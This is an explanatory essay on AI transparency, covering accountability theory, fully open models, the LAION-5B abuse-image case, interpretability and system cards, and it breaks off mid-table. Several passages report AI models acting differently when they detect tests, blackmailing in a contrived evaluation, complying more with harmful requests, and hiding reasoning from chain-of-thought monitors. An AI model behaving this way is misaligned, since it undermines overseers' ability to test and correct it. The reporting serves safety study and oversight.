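# Transparency of AI systems: what disclosure can and cannot achieve

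## What transparency means and how it is meant to produce accountability

Transparency of AI systems is the degree to which people outside a company can get accurate, relevant information about the systems it builds and its own conduct. It matters because this information is unevenly spread. A developer, the company or institute that trains an AI model, knows what material the model was trained on, how it performed in tests and what complaints have come in since its release. The people who use the model, or whose job applications it processes, usually know none of this. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) notes that statements of AI ethics now cite transparency more often than any other principle.

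People who demand transparency usually expect information to make companies answer for what they do. That requires several further steps, and the terms people use often make these steps hard to tell apart.

### Disclosure, access and accountability

Disclosure means giving a particular piece of information to the public, or in confidence to a named recipient. Access means being able to examine something directly (a model, a data set, logs, staff) rather than reading a description of it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates documentation of training data, such as the number of examples and where they came from, from access to the data, which comes in grades. At the lowest grade, an outsider can ask whether a given book or web page is in the data set and get a yes or no. At higher grades the developer hands over samples, and at the highest it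 hands over the whole data set. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained on her book learns little from a statement that the data "include copyrighted works", but even the lowest grade of access would answer her question. She can't easily find out by questioning the model, because a model can memorise a text and still not reproduce it on request.

Access can also come without disclosure. Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, without saying what data they used.

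Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a single journalist.

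The definition is deliberately narrow. An explanation has to go to a specific forum, so a report that a company publishes for anyone to read does not qualify. The actor must also feel obliged to give the explanation. Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include consequences, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because it distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He interprets "consequences" broadly to include bad publicity and penalties imposed by someone other than the forum. For example, an audit office may expose waste, and parliament may then put pressure on the minister.

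By this standard, a developer could publish its test results, release its weights and let researchers into its offices, and still be accountable to nobody if none of the readers or visitors could demand an answer or impose consequences for a bad one. Transparency gives a forum information to use in judging the developer. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports that those who apply Bovens to algorithms also consider transparency necessary but insufficient for accountability.

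Bovens had public authorities in mind, most of which already answer to a parliament or a court. It is less obvious who the forum is for a private AI company. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) keeps regulators in that role and adds the public as a third party, often acting through the courts. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* goes further, holding that being harmed through blameworthy action is almost always enough to make someone a member of the forum, entitled to demand explanations. This is a claim about who should be able to ask, and in practice someone turned down for a flat may not even know that a model was involved in the decision.

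### What there is to disclose, and to whom

Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, collected 831 proposed measures against AI risks from 13 frameworks. Those under transparency and accountability run from technical documentation and incident reports to disclosures about governance and ways for users to seek redress. The main kinds of information, with their likely recipients, are these:

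| Information | What it includes | Who might receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sources, licences, personal data, filtering, the people who labelled it | The public, in summary; writers and artists, to find their own work; researchers, as samples |
| Computing power | Amount and type of hardware, energy | Regulators, to see which models are largest; researchers on environmental costs |
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | Everyone, if the developer releases them; otherwise auditors, under controls |
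| Test results | Scores, conditions, failures, the version under test | The public, in outline; auditors and regulators, in full |
| Safeguards | Filters, monitoring, protection against theft | Auditors and regulators; the public only in outline, since details can help an attacker |
| Usage | What people do with the system, and how often | Researchers on social effects; regulators |
| Incidents | Failures, break-ins, near misses | Regulators, quickly; the people affected; the public |
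| Internal decisions | Who approved a release, on what evidence, against what objections | Boards, auditors, regulators, courts |

Public and confidential disclosure have different strengths. Anyone can check what a developer publishes, including people the developer would never have picked. But rivals and attackers read it too, so the developer leaves out a good deal. A regulator or auditor who receives information in confidence can see much more, but everyone else has to trust that recipient's skill and independence.

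In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publication alone cannot justify trust in the most capable systems, because many of the important details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to examine model internals, training processes, governance records and staff. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version. Several contributors work at organisations that assess AI models, so they know the practical obstacles but also have a stake in whether such audits are adopted.

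Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 builders and 56 policymakers. The groups wanted much the same from transparency, above all accuracy and privacy, but only 28% of users thought current transparency practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. The gap between users and builders is probably more reliable than the figure for policymakers, because the researchers recruited users and builders mainly through the same online platform but found policymakers largely through acquaintances.

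### The chain from information to conduct

Much of the theory of how disclosure changes an organisation's behaviour comes from studies of food labels, pollution registers and restaurant grades. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) studied eight American disclosure systems and described a six-part "action cycle". The cycle starts with a transparency system (1), which compels an organisation to produce new information (2). Users take the information into account (3) and act differently (4). The organisation notices the change (5) and responds (6).

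In Los Angeles County, for example, restaurants must post a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, which gave owners a reason to clean up. Disclosure can therefore change conduct without accountability in Bovens's sense, because customers can eat elsewhere without anyone requiring the owner to explain the grade. *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, also describes disclosure that works through political pressure, such as data on mortgage lending that helped community groups put pressure on banks.

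The action cycle largely assumes that the information is accurate. That is reasonable for a hygiene grade, which rests on a county inspector's visit. It is a much bigger assumption when an AI developer tests its own model and writes its own report. Adapted to AI developers, the chain therefore needs more links at the beginning:

1. The information exists, because someone ran the test or kept the record.
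2. The developer releases it, publicly or in confidence.
3. It is true, and complete enough not to mislead.
4. The recipient understands it.
5. It reaches someone able to act on it.
6. The developer changes its conduct.

A chain like this can fail most of the time even if each link usually holds. For example, if each link independently held four times out of five, the whole chain would hold about one time in four.

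Fung and colleagues found that people use new information when it has value for their own goals, when they can understand it, and when it arrives at the time and place where they choose. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets all three conditions. A long technical report, which almost nobody reads when choosing a chatbot, may meet none. In their terms, a policy has effects but is not effective when people respond to the disclosure in ways that don't serve the policy's aim. For example, a shopper who reads the label and switches to biscuits with fewer calories but more saturated fat has responded to the disclosure without reducing their risk of heart disease.

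Shen and colleagues identify three gaps in laws on training data, two of which correspond to links in this chain. Weak enforcement leaves the accuracy of disclosures in doubt (link 3), and accurate disclosures fail to change developers' practice or public understanding (links 4 and 6). The third gap, between a law's goal and the disclosures it requires, is easier to miss. For example, a law meant to protect personal information may require developers to state only that their data contains such information. Every link can then hold without the disclosure telling a person anything about her own records.

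### Three sources of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why outsiders cannot see how a machine-learning system works. Companies and governments deliberately keep details secret. Most people lack the technical skill to read code. And some systems are so large, and work so unlike human reasoning, that even an expert with full access cannot follow how an input led to an output.

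Secrecy, readers' lack of technical knowledge, and complexity call for different remedies. A statute or court order can overcome secrecy, but it doesn't help a reader who cannot understand the document. Education, journalists and other intermediaries help with that. None of these remedies is much use against complexity, because the explanation people want may not exist, even inside the company. In that case there is nothing to disclose, and the process meant to produce accountability fails at the first step. Arguments about "opening the black box" often overlook this problem. Publishing the code of a large neural network removes some of the secrecy but doesn't make the network any less complex.

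### One claim, followed through

Suppose a developer sells a model that ranks job applications. The developer also publishes a system card, which is a report on the model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. The developer states in the card that it tested the model for discrimination before release.

Somebody must first have run a test and recorded which version they used, which groups they compared and what counted as failure. *Accountability Capture* (2025), a study of record-keeping for AI, applies Bovens's model, under which such records support accountability if they help an actor give an account to a forum. A note reading "bias check done" would hardly do that. A developer that releases only this note has disclosed that a test took place but withheld the result.

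The statement can also be true but misleading. The team may have tested only in English, or run five tests and mentioned only the one that went well. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information is rarely enough to establish the precise conditions of a test, whether its conclusions apply to other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

Readers can disagree about whether a model discriminates even when its results are reported fully and honestly. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 300 in group A and 200 in group B are qualified. A model that picks exactly the qualified applicants makes no errors in either group, but it selects 30% of group A and 20% of group B. Readers who define discrimination as unequal selection rates will conclude that the model discriminates, while those who define it as unequal error rates will not. Both kinds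 of reader also rely on whoever decided which applicants were qualified.

To check the claim, a rejected applicant would need to know that a model had ranked her, see results for people like her in plain words, and have somewhere to complain. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that disclosing the proxies and procedures behind decisions exposes bias and lets people contest errors. In this case, a proxy might be a postcode that correlates with ethnicity, but nothing in the system card indicates this.

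A regulator would need the complete test report, the legal power to demand it, and a standard to judge it by. The regulator could then use complaints and employers' hiring records to check whether the test had predicted what happened in use.

To reach an independent view, an auditor would want the version that employers run, the test data, a list of every test the developer tried, including abandoned ones, and time with the staff who ran them. The auditor could then repeat the developer's test and design a harder one. Results would have to be broken down by group, because a single accuracy figure would not show differences between groups. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* (2021) recounts a study of facial recognition by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that found more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones.

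Even then, the developer could choose to retrain the model, limit it to the jobs it did well, or reword the system card.

### Three purposes

People want transparency for different purposes, and information that serves one may be useless for another. A scientist studying whether ranking models discriminate needs comparable results from many models, raw outputs, and versions that stay available long enough for someone else to repeat the work. Who approved a model's release matters little for that research, but it is close to the central question for accountability, along with what the company knew and when.

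Democratic participation needs a different kind of disclosure. In her Knight Institute essay, Hannah Bloch-Wehba takes the US Freedom of Information Act of 1966 as her model. The Act requires federal agencies to give records, subject to exemptions, to anyone who asks, and requesters don't have to give a reason. Disclosure to regulators serves expert oversight, and a "right to explanation" serves the individual whom a decision affects, but neither was designed to let the public decide whether a government should use a system at all. Bloch-Wehba writes of people subject to policing algorithms, "They want the decision not to take place at all."

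This information has to come early. A 2020 Washington State law requires agencies to prepare an "accountability report" before they acquire or use facial recognition, to seek public comment on it, and to hold at least three community meetings about it. Bovens would call this participation rather than accountability, because he defines accountability as concerning past conduct.

Bloch-Wehba concedes that freedom of information law has large gaps. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA received dozens of requests, but requesters could not get records held by its main shuttle contractor because it was a private company. The same limit, along with trade secrecy, protects vendors of AI tools from disclosure. The law hardly applies to developers that sell only to consumers and businesses.

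Critics add that ordinary people would struggle to understand the records. Bloch-Wehba largely agrees but replies that publication can create a "market for expertise", in which reporters and civil society groups learn to read such material and report what they find. This depends on the material being public. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's register of AI systems, treats disclosures as written for particular audiences and shaped by institutional incentives, which affects who can act on them. A confidential audit like the one Brundage and colleagues propose could give a regulator what it needs to judge a developer. But a town council deciding whether to buy the same system would have only the auditor's conclusion and perhaps a redacted report, leaving it much less evidence to discuss.

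## Whether anyone can have full information about an AI system

In most of the cases so far, the developer withholds something, but a few developers publish almost everything about a model, including its weights, the text they trained it on, the code they used and records of the training. They call these models "fully open". If anyone outside a company can have full information about an AI system, it should be the people who download one of these models.

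### Models released with their training data

The best-known examples come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. Developers pre-train a language model on a very large body of text, then post-train it on smaller sets of examples that shape how it responds. In its *Olmo 3* announcement, from November 2025, Ai2 promised the whole "model flow", which covers the pre-training text, the post-training data, the code, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training). Ai2's latest release, on 30 November 2026, is a set of five small models. *Introducing Olmicro* lists 1,707 checkpoints for them, along with data, code and evaluation results. Pre-training the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight processors, so a university group can repeat the work instead of relying on Ai2's description of it.

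Apertus is a Swiss project run by two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, with the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) offers weights, checkpoints from each stage of post-training, the full training and evaluation code, and every data set used, with versions and licences. Few institutions could afford a project like this. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the launch of a supercomputer with 11,000 specialised processors triggered the project. *Apertus* (2025) acknowledges a grant from the centre that runs the supercomputer.

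*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release by the chip maker AMD, which includes checkpoints from every major training stage, code, settings and data mixtures. *SwaFlow* (2026), whose models use Ai2's text, also provides the order of the training data. Anyone can resume training from any of 386 checkpoints and regenerate the data used at any step. The record is still incomplete, because the SwaFlow team saved more checkpoints than it released.

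Fully open models are competent, but none is among the most capable. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its 32-billion-parameter base model beat other fully open models and, in maths and coding, came within a few points of strong "open-weight" models, whose developers release the weights but not necessarily the data. Researchers with full access are therefore studying smaller systems, and their findings may not apply to the most capable ones.

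### What outsiders could do only because of the data

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for tracing a model's output back to its training text, which contains trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). The tool finds long stretches of the model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data, then ranks the documents that contain them. The search is fast because an index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Each comparison halves the part of the index left to search, so finding a phrase among four trillion positions takes about 42 comparisons.

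Exact matching is also OLMoTrace's main weakness. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables, and every new name broke a match. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. A match also doesn't prove that the model got the words from that document, because a stock phrase may occur in thousands of documents.

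Researchers need a different method to study influence. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Riedl and colleagues, Georgia Tech, 2026) estimates how strongly each training document affected Olmo 3's performance on tests of social and scientific reasoning. The scores for single documents were too noisy to use, so the researchers grouped documents into 576 categories by topic and format. They found that the two kinds of reasoning drew on different parts of the data. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* singles out writing with a lot of dialogue as important for social reasoning. As a check, the researchers made the model "forget" influential material, such as literature, and its social reasoning declined more than when they targeted random documents on the same topic. They describe this as partial evidence of causation. The results support statements about kinds of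 text but don't show what a particular author's book contributed.

Post-training data is smaller and easier to work with. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, examined the pairs of answers that Ai2 used to teach Olmo 3 which responses to prefer. This training improved the model's general abilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions presented as fiction. According to Ai2, Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the preferred answer went along with a harmful request and the rejected one did not. Goodfire could then change those examples and measure the effect. It also found that the model had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a behavior that developers would probably not have thought to test for.

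Checkpoints have uses outside AI safety. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) compared human brain activity with an earlier Olmo model at ten points in its training. The researchers knew of no better model of that size with enough checkpoints.

Ai2 has an interest in success stories about its own releases. Still, outsiders could not have done this work with the finished weights alone, and they did it without having to persuade the developer to answer questions.

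### LAION-5B

The most serious discovery that outsiders have made in open training data concerns LAION-5B, an index of billions of image links and captions that the German non-profit LAION compiled from the web. Developers used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

In September 2023, another researcher told David Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, that keywords in a public data set suggested it might include images of child sexual abuse (Fortune, 2023). Thiel's team used hashing, which turns an image into a short digital fingerprint that a computer can compare with those of known abuse images. The team worked with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and other groups to identify the material, and reported the links to law enforcement (Fortune, 2023).

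404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) pointed out that the researchers checked only part of the data set, so the true number is probably higher. LAION had said that it used rigorous filters to remove illegal content. After the findings, it withdrew LAION-5B and the smaller LAION-400M while it checked them.

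In 2024 LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. According to The Decoder, LAION removed 2,236 links that matched lists from its partners, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report. This removed only links that child protection groups already knew about, and it did not change models that developers had already trained on the old version.

This can be seen as a case of openness being punished. LAION received the press coverage and had to take down its main product. A company that had collected images from the same web pages but kept its list private would have faced no such inquiry, even if its data were worse. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) called the case an extreme example of developers' wider failure to keep or share clear records of their training data. Other developers could reasonably conclude that publishing nothing is safer.

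That is a real incentive, but LAION deserved part of what it suffered. Its filters had failed, and Thiel had the impression that AI enthusiasts had built the data set without much experience of the safety measures it needed. Publishing the data set was also harmful in itself, because a public index of links can lead people to illegal images. So LAION was right to withdraw it, whatever the effect on its reputation.

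Developers who disclose their data are at an unfair disadvantage to those who stay silent, because they are criticised for problems that nobody can check for in undisclosed data. LAION would not have had this disadvantage if every developer had been required to run the same hash check and let someone confirm the result. The effect of disclosure also depends on what an organisation is trying to sell. Ai2 put Goodfire's discovery of a safety problem in Olmo on its own website, because the main attraction of its models is that they are open to that kind of inspection.

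### Why a model behaves as it does

A full release removes secrecy but leaves the complexity that Burrell described. Someone who downloads Olmo can follow every multiplication and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the home page for the AI company's research on the inner workings of models, says of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

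That field of research is called interpretability. A common method breaks a model's internal activity into "features", patterns that seem to stand for something, and labels each one by looking at the text that activates it most. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows how such labels can mislead. When researchers asked a model the colour of grass, two features that both looked like "green" became active. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other had no effect, because it turned out to concern the numerical codes web designers use for colours.

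The researchers then collected ten groups of similar-looking features and asked another model to guess which feature in each group would change the answer. They scored the guesses from 0 (perfect) to 1, so random guessing would average 0.5. With the standard descriptions the score was 0.446, only slightly better than chance, at least in these deliberately difficult cases. Adding information about which later features each one connects to improved the score to 0.355.

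Researchers may also find explanations where none exist. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, take their title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got apparently meaningful results from standard statistics. They cite reports that several popular interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They propose testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is.

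Access to the training data may not be enough to explain a model's behaviour. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report on work at Google DeepMind, where researchers had both the model and the data. They tried to eliminate unwanted behaviour, such as blackmail in a contrived test, by removing the training examples that showed it, but this often failed. Another model, the "teacher", had written the example answers, and some of its habits carried over through examples that looked harmless. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the behaviour, while deleting the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda say they still don't know which examples or characteristics of the data are responsible.

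Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed for a full account of how a network's parts produce its behaviour. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this has proved difficult, and that the team now prioritises work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The team has made more progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable text. Anthropic uses these tools to monitor its models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team changed its priorities partly because the work has become more urgent. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. A team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

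Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, is less pessimistic about full understanding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in a single neuron. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one old image model made sense, but 99–100% did after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and data. Cammarata thinks people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but calls this a working hypothesis. In a friendly reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that when companies keep a model's design secret, nobody outside them knows whether these techniques work on it.

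If Cammarata is right, the barrier to full information is lower than Lindsey's team has found. But someone who knew what each neuron responds to would still need to work out how very many of them combine to produce one answer. The safest conclusion is that nobody has a complete explanation of a large model today, and that whether anyone ever will have one is an open question.

### New settings and real use

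Even a good explanation of a model's past behaviour may not predict what the model does next. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 sequences of 100 words, and although nearly all are gibberish, there are still far too many sensible ones to test. Outsiders with full access can run any test, but they still have to work out which tests to run.

Some aspects of an AI system are predictable. A trend line that Ai2 fitted to the four smaller Olmicro models predicted the largest model's average benchmark score to within 0.3 points. Goodfire's method also predicted some changes in Olmo's behaviour before a full training run. But an average over many tests is much easier to forecast than a rare failure in an unfamiliar situation.

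Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, its rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers weakened the internal pattern associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Ordinary testing had missed the problem completely, which is a good argument for access to a model's internals and for using tools that work only partially. The rate in real use may not be 8%, because the correction was only partial.

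A fully open release can leave everyone knowing less about how people use a model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can keep records of the conversations. When people download Olmo and run it on their own computers, neither Ai2 nor anyone else has such records. A researcher could know every document in the training data and still not know whether people mostly use the model for homework or for fraud.

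### Ten limits of transparency

Long before the current generation of models, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without knowing* that seeing inside a system is a poor basis for governing it. The article sets out ten limits of transparency as an ideal. Some are reasons to think full transparency is impossible, others that it would be insufficient, and others only that it would have drawbacks. The article doesn't group them this way, but the distinction affects what conclusion each limit supports.

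| Limit | The problem | What it implies about full transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected from power | Exposure changes nothing if nobody can act on it | Insufficient |
| Harmful | Publication can threaten privacy and expose vulnerable people | Costly |
| Intentionally occluding | A flood of material hides what matters | Insufficient |
| False binaries | People argue as if the choice were total secrecy or total openness | None of the three; a flaw in the debate |
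| Neoliberal models of agency | Individuals have to find, read and judge the information themselves | Insufficient |
| No necessary gain in trust | People react differently to the same disclosure | Insufficient, if trust is the aim |
| Professional boundary work | Experts guard their knowledge, and some of it is unwritten | Costly, and in part impossible |
| Seeing over understanding | Looking inside doesn't show how a system behaves | Insufficient |
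| Technical limitations | Even the builders can't explain the system | Impossible at present |
| Temporal limitations | The system changes after anyone describes it | Impossible for a system that keeps changing |

Of the limits on transparency that Ananny and Crawford describe, the technical one has held up best. They mention Google's photo app, which labelled Black people as gorillas. Engineers had complete access to the system but could not say exactly where the fault was. Interpretability research in 2026 is much more advanced, but the failure of Engels and Nanda's filters is the same kind of problem.

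Time seriously limits what outsiders can know about a chatbot that its developer updates every few weeks, because their findings may describe a version that no longer exists. This limit hardly applies to downloaded weights, which stay the same for as long as someone keeps a copy. It therefore depends on how a developer distributes its model, which the developer can change.

Drawing on work about how children learn, Ananny and Crawford argue that people need to handle and change a complex system to understand it, not just look at it. This is a strong objection to transparency that consists of documents, but it is almost an argument for fully open models, which outsiders can handle and change. Goodfire got its findings by changing parts of the training process and measuring what happened.

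Volume can also hide things, whether or not anyone intends it. The article gives the example of an organisation that answers a records request by printing hundreds of reams of paper. Open training data is far larger. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 20,000 years to get through four trillion tokens. Search tools help a great deal, as OLMoTrace and the hash checks on LAION-5B showed, but they find only what someone looks for.

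The limit concerning power most weakens the hope that information alone will change how companies behave. Ananny and Crawford observe that exposure works through shame, so it needs a target that shame can hurt. They give the example of data brokers, which have stayed in business despite many calls for transparency. LAION withdrew its data at once, but it was a small non-profit with a reputation among researchers to protect, and it would be a mistake to expect the same of every company. Somebody must therefore also be able to impose consequences, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires, though this limit does not make full information impossible to get.

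The ten limits rest on a more general claim that an algorithmic system includes the people who build and use it and the institutions around them, as well as code and data. An observer should therefore look across the system as well as inside it. Taken strictly, this makes full information impossible, because the system has no boundary at which the observer could stop. The same is true of a hospital or a railway, but inspectors still learn useful things about those. The claim is more helpful as a warning about what the releases above leave out. People who download Olmo won't learn what its developers argued about in meetings or which ideas they dropped without recording them.

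### Whether an unreachable ideal is still useful

Full transparency can be a reasonable goal even though nobody can reach it, because some developers can still be more transparent than others. If one developer releases weights and another releases the same kind of weights plus the training data, outsiders can learn everything from the second release that they could from the first, and more. This comparison doesn't require either developer to have released everything.

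Two releases are harder to compare when each contains something the other lacks. Suppose one company publishes its training data but nothing about how people use its model, and another does the reverse. A novelist checking whether her book was used would prefer the first release, while a sociologist studying how people use the model would prefer the second. Anyone who ranks the two has to decide how much each kind of information counts, and so do the researchers who give companies transparency scores. Ranking by quantity alone would also reward the organisation with the hundreds of reams of paper. Ananny and Crawford still accept that access to code may be necessary for accountability, and they want people to use the ten limits to work out what else is needed to hold a given system accountable.

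### The dispute over "open"

Because openness comes in degrees, people disagree about which models count as open. Ai2 notes that researchers often get only a model's final weights, without the checkpoints, data or code they would need to study how it developed. Many companies nonetheless call these models open, or even open source.

The settled meaning of "open source" in software is that anyone may use, study, change and share the program, and they get the source code to do so. The Open Source Initiative, the American non-profit that maintains that definition, published a version for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not the data itself. Supporters of this compromise point out that developers can't lawfully share some data,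 such as medical records, and that a stricter rule would exclude useful models trained on it. Critics reply that a description is no substitute for the data. Running OLMoTrace or checking training images against a list of hashes requires the data itself.

"Open-washing" is the charge that a company claims credit for openness without providing much of it. Meta's Llama models are the usual example. Meta called them open source, but it did not release the training data, and its licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. The Open Source Initiative said the models were not open source. The label can bring legal benefits as well as publicity, because the European Union's AI Act exempts some open-source models from part of its documentation duties.

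Weights alone are still valuable. Outsiders who have them can run whatever tests they like, study the model's internal activity, and keep a copy that the developer can't quietly replace, though they can't look up the data the model was trained on.

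## What developers publish about their models

Outsiders without a model's weights or training data depend mostly on documents its developer writes about it. Developers began publishing these documents voluntarily. Some laws now require parts of them, but developers still decide most of what they include.

### From model cards to system cards

Two proposals from 2018 gave these documents their form. Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that every data set should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. Its creators would answer standard questions about why they made the data set, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card, a page or two on what a trained model is for and how well it performs. They wanted developers to break results down by group. One of their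 examples gave separate error rates for older and younger men and women for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

Unlike a smile detector, which has one task, a chatbot has thousands, and its behaviour also depends on the filters and instructions that the developer adds around the model. Developers therefore began to publish system cards, which cover the whole product. OpenAI published an early example for GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both use the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards that stop it performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a description of the model alone would not distinguish them. The card is more than 200 pages long, but hardly any leading developer publishes a comparable datasheet for its training data.

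### GPT-6 Astra's system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) covers one of the most capable models of the autumn. It includes tests of whether the model behaves as its developer intends (alignment) and of how easily a monitor can follow its reasoning. Like other recent models, Astra writes out a "chain of thought" while it works towards an answer, and OpenAI checks that text for signs of misbehaviour.

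Some of the results in the card are unflattering, which suggests that OpenAI did not treat it purely as marketing. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". It also found that Astra can do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning, and has more control over the reasoning it does write out.

OpenAI revised the card six days later. According to the change log, the new version clarifies which alignment tests researchers built after training, and how training relates to a "honeypot" test, which offers the model an apparent chance to misbehave. This affects what the results mean, because a model trained on situations like those in a test may do well on it without behaving better elsewhere. OpenAI also expanded its discussion of limitations, adding that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable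 in other settings. People who read the card on the day of release, when most of the press coverage appeared, had a less clear account of these points.

The most important gap concerns the model's design. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites press reports that Astra has a "looped" architecture, which would let it do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. Readers therefore know that the model has become harder to monitor, but not why. Other developers disclose no more about design. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI report on the Claude models that Anthropic released in June 2026, lists the number of parameters, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed, although Anthropic published a lengthy system card.

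Much of what OpenAI does disclose is impossible for readers to check. In a shorter safety overview, OpenAI states that Astra responds more safely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests, some from real use and others from people trying to provoke bad responses. Outsiders can't see those requests, so they can't tell how OpenAI selected them or whether they would have judged the responses the same way. They can put their own requests to the model, but that is a different test. For the results on reasoning, Davies and Bearman point out that nobody can reproduce a developer's scores without the raw text of the reasoning. Readers also can't tell whether OpenAI ran other tests and left them out, a problem with any developer's own report.

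### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

System cards are also hard to compare because each company chooses its own headings. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton have tried to solve this by asking every company the same questions. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index covers developers of foundation models, the large, general-purpose models that other products build on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, which took a year to produce.

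1. The team writes 100 yes-or-no indicators. In 2025, 34 were "upstream" (data, computing power and other resources), 30 concerned the model itself, and 36 were "downstream" (use, policies and monitoring after release). One asks whether the developer discloses the cost of building the model, and another whether it publishes a change log.
2. The team selects companies and settles on one flagship model for each.
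3. It gathers evidence on every indicator, either from a report that the company submits or by searching public sources.
4. Two researchers score each company on each indicator separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions, and discussed the other 138 until they reached a consensus.
5. Each company receives its scores and can contest them, correct the record or disclose more. In 2025 this raised scores by 9.7 points on average.

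A company's total is the number of indicators it meets, so each indicator is worth one point regardless of its importance. Scorers judge whether a statement is specific enough to earn the point, but they do not check whether it is true against the company's records.

The researchers have gathered evidence differently for each edition. In 2023 they searched the web. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which could include information that was not yet public. In 2025 seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers prepared reports on six others with help from an AI agent. On average, for each of those six companies, the agent found material the researchers had missed on 13 indicators and missed material they had found on eight. The researchers still had to check everything the agent found, because some of it only looked relevant.

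Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as companies that did not. They know things that no search would find, but they may also be more open to begin with. On six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether the weights are available, they still met 4.6 on average, compared with 3.5 for the others.

### The three editions

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Lowest | Among the least disclosed subjects |
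|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 | Real-world impact (11%), data workers and computing power (17%) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode/Hugging Face/ServiceNow, 85 | Adept, 33 | Access to data (7%), real-world impact (15%) |
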